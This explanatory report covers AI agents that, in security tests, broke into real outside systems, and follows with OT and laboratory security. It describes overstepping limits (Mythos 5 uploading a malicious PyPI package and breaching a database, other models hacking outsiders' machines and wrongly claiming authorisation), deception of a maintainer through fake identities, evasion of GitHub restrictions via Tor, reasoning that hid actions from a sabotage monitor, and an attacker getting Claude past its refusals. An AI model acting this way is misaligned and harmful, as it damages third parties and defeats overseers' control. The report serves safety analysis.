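Freestone also writes that internet access was switched on to measure the model's hacking ability, whereas Anthropic calls the access a misconfiguration. Both accounts could be true if Irregular intended the connection while Anthropic's prompt stated that there was none, which would fit the misunderstanding Anthropic described.

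Irregular also tests models for OpenAI and Meta, and similar incidents happened in those tests. Freestone describes another model that strayed to a site with a name like its target's and found login details that somebody had already posted publicly elsewhere. Freestone doesn't name the developer, but it was probably OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to "three breaches, three labs, one vendor" and mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

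The Next Web concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for AI testing rather than in independent failures by the models. A shared supplier explains why the same kind of opening appeared repeatedly, but not what the models did once they were through it. The models behaved differently in the other three incidents than in this one.

### A package that ran on 15 real systems

Claude Mythos 5 had to break into another fictional company. Early in the run, it found credentials inside the exercise that, unknown to Anthropic, gave it a route to the internet. It also read in a document that the company's staff installed a certain Python package. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that package's name on PyPI, the public registry that most Python software comes from, and wait for the fictional company to install it.

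Publishing on PyPI requires an account, and the model took more than 1,300 actions to get one and upload the package. These included trying to use credentials for payment services and to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by this point that this was no longer just an exercise.

The package ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One company's scanner exposed credentials while checking the package, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the company's live database. Mythos 5 had no information about the company when it published the package.

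The scanner was meant to run software that might be malicious, so it was a bad place for a credential that could give access to a live database. This looks like incidental access on the victim's side as well as the attacker's. The other 14 systems ran the same package, and Anthropic reports no similar loss from them.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 carried on, and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

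The model had considered that all this might be real, and wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". But it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The authorities were genuine and the year was correct. When the security companies' scanners began installing its package, it took them for a scripted part of the exercise.

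Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but wrongly treated itself as authorized to attack it. Mythos 5's output included the claim that nothing it touched was real. If that were true, it would not have needed anyone's permission.

### Two models that lost their targets

The other two incidents began when the assigned target became unreachable.

An internal research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, was working on a target through a gateway. The test's settings let the target run for only 24 hours, and when it shut down, the model searched for it. The model could route its traffic through the exercise's machines, which had unrestricted internet access.

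The agent spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the internet. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and assumed that neighbouring machines were exercises for other contestants. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, using tokens and passwords it had collected. It downloaded files there and installed a script for controlling the system remotely. Then it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

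The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. Because the task was now impossible, the model tried to end it, but the command failed due to a bug in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the task seven more times.

The model then found the same route to the internet that the internal research model later used, and got into an outside party's machine. A password in a file there gave it administrator access. It collected more credentials, changed the system's settings to make access easier and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token allowance.

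In this case, being able to reach the machines was enough for the model to treat them as part of the exercise, even without a matching name. It did so in 87% of the passages of reasoning that Anthropic examined, and it did not ask in any of them whether it had authorisation. When the researchers asked it, the model said every time that it was authorised.

Both incidents might have been avoided if the models had been able to give up. The researchers added an instruction to the internal model's transcript that let it end the task without penalty if the test environment had failed. When they restarted the model from the point where it found that its target was down, it quit within four turns in every rerun. When they restarted it from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of reruns. A working exit takes little effort to add,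 but it seems to help most before the model has started looking for other ways to finish.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped by itself.

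By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the models' behaviour to two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have relied on the models' statements about their beliefs to make such strong claims about what they believed. The same caution applies to the PocketOS agent's confession.

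The evidence of biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. The researchers showed each tool result from the incident, without context, to a separate copy of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases. The internal research model showed a smaller gap, 66% against 31%, in the period when it was actively considering whether the systems were real.

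These comparisons probably exaggerate the bias. The copies had to say whether each result was real, while Mythos 5 often didn't address the question. The copies also hadn't read a prompt saying there was no internet access. A model that trusts its operator has some reason to interpret ambiguous evidence in line with what the operator told it.

Resampling avoids part of this problem, because the prompt stays the same and only the evidence changes. Adding signs that the system was real when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan raised the share of reruns in which it said the system was or might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went on acting outside the exercise stayed at around 45%. This is hard to reconcile with the July explanation that it acted as it did because it believed everything was simulated.

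Mythos 5 completely stopped uploading the package by its original route only when the researchers added an unambiguous line saying that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

They also tried reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic had suggested in July that the models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope. That may be right, since a rule given at the start could prevent the first wrong step. But some of these runs went on for more than 1,800 actions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around a rule about scope.

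The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When the researchers restarted it from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within 130 actions, but if its decisions are closely correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

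The researchers also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into words. They found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive.

The first explanation of what caused the incidents is consistent with the revised one. Anthropic still believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models' behaviour explains why an open connection led to so much damage.

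Biased reasoning also weakens a safeguard meant to catch it. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor designed to spot sabotage and unusually reckless actions after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports the design of the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, which receives an agent's actions but not its explanations. That reviewer would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, possibly because the reviewer is instructed to allow normal capture-the-flag work.

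### How often other models do the same

Seven runs give little evidence of how common this behaviour is, so Anthropic built simulated versions. In one simulation, a model gets a capture-the-flag task that it can solve only by going outside the stated scope. The researchers counted the runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another simulation, a model gets ordinary technical work that it can't complete without testing or crossing the edge of its sandbox.

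| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag task | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises the drop on the capture-the-flag task from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 to roughly 30% for its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But both newer models still did worse on this task than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, two of the models involved in the real incidents. The figures suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually bad more than they suggest that each generation is safer than the last. The improvement on leaving the sandbox is clearer. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on that measure, although its chart puts Sonnet 4.6 higher.

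The rates are not estimates of what happens in normal use, because the simulation software is designed to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users give agents impossible tasks with unclear limits. Anthropic also used language models to grade the results, and its staff could not check every result.

Every model that did something severely harmful also said that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these tests that was true. An agent that behaves badly only in simulations would be no danger, but Mythos 5 said the same thing while it was on the real internet, so a model's statement that it is in a simulation is little reassurance.

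Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it regrets releasing a version trained without tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. It had also trained a version with some of these tasks, but employees found the one without them much more usable. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model.

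Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models caused the harm. The company published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the case it considers most worrying. It also signed an agreement for METR, the nonprofit that helped examine the Hugging Face attack, to investigate all four incidents independently. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to other transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

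In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Five days later, METR published separate work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). This review relied solely on the company's August risk report, so it can't confirm or correct the account of the incidents. METR also checked its own tests for similar behaviour. After an initial scan, it had no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider during them (METR, 2026).

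### AISI's tests, where internet access was deliberate

The AISI case involved some of the same behaviour without the mistaken connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws this contrast, and AISI's *Incident Report* gives the details.

The agents had to solve a security challenge on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and so AISI could see what they could do under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also had the developers' filters against misuse switched off.

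In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort, so the number of runs is more informative than the number of actions.

In that effort, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

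The agents ran separately, but internet access let them communicate through GitHub, much as OpenAI's agents had through the package server. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts.

A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had been using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no real-world harm from them, but acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being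 vigilant.

No agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The sandbox protected AISI, but it wasn't designed to protect the open-source project, because the test included an internet connection.

AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that the task could not be solved within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way, because AISI had not thought that models with safety training needed telling. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI is unsure when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It plans a separate independent review by METR.

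AISI granted the access on purpose, but much of it was incidental to what the agents needed. They needed to download tools, and the same connection let them open accounts, publish code and write to strangers. A list of approved websites might not have prevented this, because it would probably have included GitHub, an obvious source of tools where users can also publish code. A useful limit would have to let agents download from a site without letting them post to it.

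AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and is now building them into its cyber ranges. It will also require a positive reason for granting internet access and monitor tests while they run. It admits it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

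## From an office network towards a water system: Monterrey, January 2026

In January 2026, an unknown attacker used AI models to search the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico. One of them, Anthropic's Claude, identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable target, although the attacker had not asked it to look for one. The attempts to log in failed. The earlier incidents mostly harmed data and software, but a successful login might have given access to operational technology (OT) and, through it, physical equipment.

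### Why office networks connect to OT

A water utility could run its pumps on a network with no outside connections, but much of its other work depends on data from the equipment. It bills customers by the volume they use, managers want to see faults without visiting the site, and planners use past measurements to decide which pumps to replace. The companies that supply and maintain the equipment also often want to log in from their own offices.

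Most of these jobs only require information to leave the OT network. Remote maintenance is the main exception, because an engineer may have to change a setting. If a connection built for reports can also carry commands back, it provides incidental access that an intruder in the office network may be able to use.

NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that five US agencies issued in August, recommends putting an intermediate network between the office and OT. Where the office only needs records of past measurements, a one-way gateway can let data out of OT and nothing back in. The advisory also recommends requiring a second proof of identity from everyone who logs in to OT remotely.

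The advisory also tells owners to check for unauthorised routes between the two networks and warns that those who rely on outside contractors may not realise their equipment is exposed. US government teams found owners making such mistakes when they tested large organisations' networks.

### What happened at the utility

The Monterrey intrusion was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, discovered it after finding material from the attacks online, including long conversations with Claude. Gambit asked Dragos, which sells OT security, to examine the intrusion at the water utility. The main public account is Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, which summarises a longer report the company released on May 6.

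The attacker seems to have mainly wanted personal data. According to ThePrint's *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude to steal Mexican tax & voter data* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg article, Gambit thought the attacker aimed to collect many government employees' identities. Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion and writing and running the tools. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

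The attacker first told Claude that the work was part of a bug bounty, in which an organisation pays people to find flaws in its systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs. The attacker eventually got past its safeguards, though Claude still refused some later requests. OpenAI told Bloomberg that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its usage policies. That is hard to reconcile with the work that Gambit and Dragos attribute to GPT models, unless OpenAI was referring to different requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both banned the accounts involved.

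By January the attacker was inside the utility's office network and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server that collected data from industrial equipment and passed it to office systems. The server also had a web page, accessible from the internal network, for monitoring and controlling that equipment. The attacker could therefore at least reach the login page of a machine that the office and industrial sides shared.

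Claude recognised the server as a gateway to OT within hours of the attacker getting into the office network. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that Claude rated the server as high-value for its relevance to critical infrastructure and recommended prioritising it. Claude then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts.

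All of them failed because the password held, though Claude had rated it the most promising way in. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had accessed any control system or seen any of the utility's industrial operations.

### How good the evidence is

Dragos based its analysis on more than 350 items from the intrusion, mostly scripts that the AI had written. These are good evidence of what the attacker tried, but weaker evidence that nothing else happened, since the attacker may not have kept a record of everything. Still, an attacker who had got into the control systems would probably have left some sign of it among so many files.

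The utility has not publicly confirmed the intrusion. Its representative told Bloomberg that it had detected no intrusions or major vulnerabilities in the second half of 2025, but that period does not include January 2026. Mexico's tax authority, another reported victim, said it found no evidence of a breach in its access logs.

The number of victims is uncertain. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Gambit counted nine government agencies, while the download page for Dragos' full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, lists 11 government organisations plus the utility.

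Some secondary reports are less reliable. Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026) dates the breach to late 2024 and attributes it to a named group. Dragos dates it to January 2026, considers the attacker unknown and found no overlap with any group it tracks.

### How much the model contributed

Claude identified a more dangerous industrial system next to the office network without a prompt about industrial systems. Dragos argues that this matters because far more attackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about operational technology (OT). Many attackers who can break into an office network would not recognise an industrial gateway, or would not bother with it. If a model points out the gateway and suggests a way in, more of them may try to break into it.

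The argument is plausible, and Monterrey is a direct example of its first step. But it is one case, and an experienced human intruder might also have recognised the gateway. Dragos believes that identifying it by hand would typically have taken considerably longer, though this is a judgement about other intrusions rather than a measured comparison.

The Monterrey attempt ended at a login page, before anyone needed to know how to operate a pump. It doesn't show that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge," a stronger claim that Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, made to Cybersecurity Dive. Tests on simulated industrial networks are better evidence of what models can do once past a login page.

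A person started the campaign, gave Claude its tasks and worked around its refusals. According to Gambit, the attacker also broke into several of the organisations by hand. Dragos describes the techniques as well known and says it has not seen autonomous AI disrupt industrial systems in real attacks. Dragos sells OT security and has little commercial reason to play down the threat, which makes its account more credible.

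Dragos's advice deserves more caution. It concludes that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that organisations also need to monitor their OT networks, but it sells such monitoring and advertises its product on the report's download page. The Monterrey case is weak evidence for monitoring because prevention worked there. Monitoring may still be a good idea, since the next password might be easier to guess.

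Three months after Dragos published its findings, NSA said attackers were using AI to write scripts aimed at programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that directly run machinery. They were looking for controllers in the United States that were exposed to the internet or poorly separated from other networks. The US agencies behind the advisory thought the attackers were mostly exploring and preparing for later disruption, and the advisory reports no physical damage. But it does suggest that attackers were using AI to do more than recognise industrial systems. The scripts relied on known weaknesses and public information, so the agencies' main advice was to install updates, strengthen passwords and take the controllers off the internet.

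### Colonial Pipeline: a shutdown without a breach of OT

An intruder can stop OT without reaching it. In May 2021, ransomware criminals got into the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used the password to an old remote-access account that the company no longer meant to keep active and that required no second proof of identity. The account was a simple case of incidental access, since nobody needed it for any task.

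There was no sign that the ransomware had reached the computers controlling the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, and its chief executive, Joseph Blount, told senators that the company did so to keep the attack from spreading to those computers. The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, and petrol stations in several states ran out of fuel. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

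The shutdown made sense if Colonial couldn't be sure that the barrier between its networks would hold. If it had trusted that barrier, it might have kept pumping while it cleaned up the office network. Press reports at the time said Colonial shut down because the attack had affected billing and it could not tell how much to charge for the fuel it delivered. If so, better separation would not have been enough, because Colonial needed the office systems to bill customers even if the pumps could run without them.

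### Poland: default passwords and a shared mobile network

In Poland, attackers did reach industrial equipment. On December 29, 2025, they attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams. The report attributes all of these attacks to one attacker and does not describe an AI agent choosing targets or moving through the networks.

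The attacker aimed to cause destruction. Each wind or solar farm connects to the grid through a substation, which is usually unstaffed and which the grid operator monitors and controls remotely. At each substation, a device that served as both firewall and remote-access point accepted logins from the internet without a second proof of identity. CERT Polska reports that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across many sites. One stolen login could therefore have given the attacker access to several farms, but the attacker destroyed the logs that might have shown how each break-in happened.

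Many of the farms had divided their internal networks into segments. This didn't help much, because the attacker had administrator control of the device that enforced the divisions. Inside the networks, the attacker found controllers and other equipment that still had the default passwords set by their makers or installers, and used those passwords to disable the equipment.

The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. The attacker could have interrupted generation at the affected farms, according to CERT Polska, but even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time.

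At the farms, the attacker logged in to operators' computers that had a default administrator password and destroyed data on them. When someone had set a different password, the attacker tried to break it and failed, so the data survived. As in Monterrey, an ordinary password stopped an intruder who had already got past the outer defences.

At the large heat plant, the attacker had gained privileged accounts that let them move without restriction through the organisation's systems. Security software detected and blocked the destructive program. Because the plant's preventive barriers had already failed, this case supports Dragos's argument for detection better than Monterrey does.

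In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the same campaign had hit a second heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents. It said its investigation had taken more than three months. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attack to a wind farm that had no apparent business with the plant.

The grid operator ran a private mobile data network to communicate with equipment at many sites, including these two. The wind farm had a router on the network, and the heat plant had a controller. Neither needed to contact the other, but the network was effectively flat, so any device could connect to any other, even one at a different company.

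From the wind farm's router, the attacker found the plant's controller, which still had its default administrator password. The controller was also connected to the plant's own industrial network, so the attacker could reach that network too. After about a week of exploring, the attacker stopped a steam turbine and the system that treated the plant's process water.

The operators responded quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The staff first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day, and began repairs while the attacker was still in the network. They reloaded backups of the controllers' programs, which shortened the outage but erased logs that investigators could have used.

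Changing the default password on the plant's controller might have stopped this attack, but changing a password is not always enough. Someone had changed the default password on the wind farm's router, and the attacker still got in, though CERT Polska could not determine how. Its recommendations therefore focus on the connection. It advises grid operators to prevent devices on such networks from contacting each other, and advises plants not to trust a private network they don't control any more than they trust the internet. Its survey found that the open configuration was common in Poland.

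In a graph of which systems can reach which others, the mobile network has the same role as OpenAI's package server. A plant could have checked every connection it deliberately made and still missed the wind farm, because the route between them ran through a network that someone else managed.

### What the guidance on AI in OT recommends

Almost four weeks before the Polish attack, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary advice for organisations that want to use AI alongside industrial equipment. It covers AI that an owner installs, not an attacker's agent like the one in Monterrey. But following its advice on connections would limit both, because it restricts what the network allows any user to do.

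The guidance arranges systems by the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels, with the equipment at the bottom and the business systems at the top.

| Level | What is there | AI uses described in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and devices that act on the physical process | Supplying data to train predictive models |
| 1 | Controllers that regulate a process | Small predictive models, for example to detect anomalies |
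| 2 | Operators' screens and supervision of one process | Predictive models that spot early signs of faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records of past measurements | Predicting maintenance needs and advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business systems | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

Language models and agents therefore typically belong at the top level, where they may work on data exported from OT. Keeping them there is sensible, but they may still be able to reach lower levels. At Monterrey, Claude was working at the top, in the office network, when it found a server that led to the levels below.

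The most important recommendation is therefore that the OT network should push the necessary data out to the AI system, without giving the AI system persistent access back in. Where data has to reach the business network, CISA recommends one-way transfers and an intermediate store whose use the owner audits. The stated aim is to keep the AI system from becoming "a persistent attack path into OT."

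Under the principle of least privilege, a connection should allow only what its task requires. A model that predicts when a generator will need repair has to read measurements, but it does not have to send the generator commands. The gateway at Monterrey offered both monitoring and control, and a password stopped the attacker from using it. If the office had received only a one-way copy of the data, an attacker who guessed the password to that copy would have seen measurements but gained no control over equipment.

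Pushing data out also creates a risk, because collecting operational data in one place gives attackers a new target. The guidance warns that they could use the data to plan more precise damage. Network diagrams and safety information are especially valuable because they stay accurate for years. Owners therefore have to limit what they export as well as what they let in.

Some access may come about without anyone at the plant deciding to grant it. Suppliers now build AI into some industrial devices, and the AI features may need an internet connection. The guidance tells owners to ask suppliers where the models run, whether the product can work without constant internet access, and how to switch the AI features off. Any new remote connection should go through the barriers the owner already uses between the office network and OT.

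The guidance also recommends logging an AI system under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines, which rules out shared credentials.

The guidance's strongest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used" for safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Its advice on control in general is less strict. It says owners should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation if the AI fails.

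Human approval is a weaker safeguard than the one-way connection. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve almost all of its requests, and plant operators may also get used to agreeing. The guidance describes a similar problem when it warns that false alarms distract operators and that staff who rely on AI may miss what it misses. It also warns that staff may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. It recommends training them to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses, and to keep practising the work they would have to take over.

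## Laboratory equipment that AI models can operate

Many research laboratories also use computers to control equipment, and some now connect AI models to that equipment on purpose. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's cloud laboratory in Boston. People submit experiments to the laboratory remotely through software, and robots do most of the work.

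GPT-5's task was to find a cheaper mixture for producing a test protein. Over six rounds in six months, it cut the cost by 40% compared with the best published result. The main account is *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. Two companies funded the project and every author has worked for one of them, so nobody independent has checked the paper's description of the controls.

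### From GPT-5's designs to the machines

GPT-5 wrote each design as a file in a fixed format, listing what should go into each of the 384 small wells on a plate. It did not send commands to the machines. Software checked each file against rules on layout, available ingredients and permitted volumes. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed. In two of the six rounds, these automatic checks are the only review the researchers describe before they chose which designs to run.

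Other software turned each chosen design into instructions for Catalyst, the program that runs Ginkgo's equipment. Ginkgo's staff had written all the underlying procedures. The researchers deliberately kept GPT-5 out of this step, so the model could change what went into a plate but not what the robots did with the plate.

People prepared the supplies and loaded and unloaded the machines, and six Ginkgo employees helped monitor the laboratory remotely. Smith, Wong and colleagues don't say who could stop a run. Staff could presumably have refused to load a plate, but that would not have stopped a run the robots had already started.

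Two flawed designs out of 480 passed the software's checks. In one, GPT-5 tried to fit in too many ingredients and exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, its unit conversion error left out most of the ingredients. The second design was useless as an experiment, but the robots could still carry it out, which was mainly what the software checked.

The researchers write that they found both flaws after running the plates. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives a different account of the first flaw. It says GPT-5 had set the amount of water to a negative number, and Ginkgo's technicians noticed but ran the plate anyway, at a slightly larger volume. If so, the technicians caught the mistake before the run and decided that it didn't matter.

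They were probably right, since each well held less than a drop of liquid. But the same kind of mistake could be serious elsewhere. Smith, Hanke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* that a unit conversion error could lead an automated laboratory to make a dangerous quantity of a toxic substance. The laboratory's safety systems may be designed only for the intended amount.

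### Other routes to the same equipment

The controls on GPT-5's designs apply only to design files, so they don't stop someone who reaches the equipment another way, such as through an employee's login or a manufacturer's maintenance connection. OpenAI had a similar problem in its hacking tests a few months later, when agents without direct internet access reached the internet through a server meant for installing software.

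For the last three rounds, the researchers gave GPT-5 access to the internet, a computer and the code that checked its designs. They don't say what else the computer could connect to. It may well have had no connection to Ginkgo's equipment, since GPT-5 sent its designs from OpenAI in San Francisco. Giving a model the checking code is harmless if the laboratory rechecks every design with a copy the model can't change, but the researchers don't say whether Ginkgo did this.

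GPT-5 could also affect the laboratory through its staff. It had no permission to order anything, but it suggested new ingredients in its notes, and the researchers bought those they could find for sale and let it use them in later designs. This arrangement was fairly safe because a person decided on each purchase.

Ginkgo opened its cloud laboratory to outside customers in March 2026 and now accepts orders from AI agents. Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents* describes a fixed list of services, each with its own required information. An agent that submits an order receives a link to a payment page, so it can't complete the order by itself unless it can pay. An agent with a company payment card might be able to. Companies that use such services should treat the card as a laboratory credential.

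Some newer systems may give models more control than GPT-5 had. Ginkgo is building an automated laboratory for the drug company Novo. Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that the technology can connect to agents that write experimental procedures. In the GPT-5 project, Ginkgo's staff wrote the procedures themselves.

### From Coscientist to a laboratory in Toronto

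Coscientist, published in 2023, was an early demonstration of this kind of work. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes it as a system in which agents based on GPT-4 organised chemical experiments. Language models have since become a more common way to operate laboratory software. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that this calls for greater reliability, because a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. People make such mistakes too. In one laboratory, a dosing machine's glass door broke because a programmer had left out the command to open it.

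At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots make and test new materials overnight with nobody in the room. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that a jam or a spill halts the work and alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed and try to fix it. The automatic halt is a good safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone being awake. The remote login is useful too, but it is another route to the equipment, so it needs its own protection.

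Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, give the clearest account of an attempt to control how an agent reaches laboratory equipment. At the University of Toronto, they had an agent choose which samples to measure on an instrument that identifies chemicals. The agent could submit requests but could not reach the instrument directly. A researcher first approved limits on the samples, the method and the number of measurements, and separately switched the agent on. The agent could then work alone, and once went almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher.

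The agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 requests:

| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched the agent on | 1 | Agent's software |
| The agent had already set up this campaign | 2 | Agent's software |
| The agent kept repeating the same request | 3 | Agent's software |
| The sample was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's software |
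| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

Only the first of these refusals concerned the agent's authorisation to use the instrument. The others mostly prevented duplicates and collisions, so the trial provides little evidence of how well the system would stop an agent determined to get more access. Nobody used the emergency stop during the trial, so that is untested too.

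About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher decided to measure every sample and raised the maximum number of measurements from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to change an approved limit, so someone edited the stored record directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this bypassed the approval process. The change was legitimate, but an agent or intruder able to edit the same record could presumably have raised the limit too.

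People could also operate the instrument directly through the manufacturer's software. Laboratories need this for ordinary work, but it means they have to protect the instrument's computer as well as the agent's route to it.

For now, the work of connecting equipment also limits what agents can reach. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a common way for agents to operate instruments, describes a laboratory whose software needed hand-written adapters for 16 types of device. A common standard would save much of this work, but would also make it easier to connect an agent to more instruments than it needs.

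Laboratories are also becoming more connected to each other. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) describes a US federal project to link cloud laboratories through shared networking and data standards. The shared network need not be flat, but the attack on the Polish heat plant shows why each laboratory should check what the others can reach through it.

### What is known about laboratory networks

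Laboratory instruments can be on a network even outside an automated laboratory. *Cyberbiosecurity in high-containment laboratories* notes that many ordinary instruments collect data through a connected computer. *Genetic Information Insecurity as State of the Art*, a 2020 review of DNA sequencing, found insecure, outdated operating systems among the equipment, and found that most laboratories needed remote internet connections for maintenance, data transfer and analysis. As with OT, remote maintenance may need a connection that carries commands as well as data.

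The best official example is the US agency CISA's advisory *Illumina Universal Copy Service*, which SecureWorld (2023) dates to April 27, 2023. It covers two weaknesses in software used on many of Illumina's sequencing machines. One received the maximum severity score of 10. The other was that the software ran with privileges it didn't need. An attacker could have changed a machine's settings, software or data.

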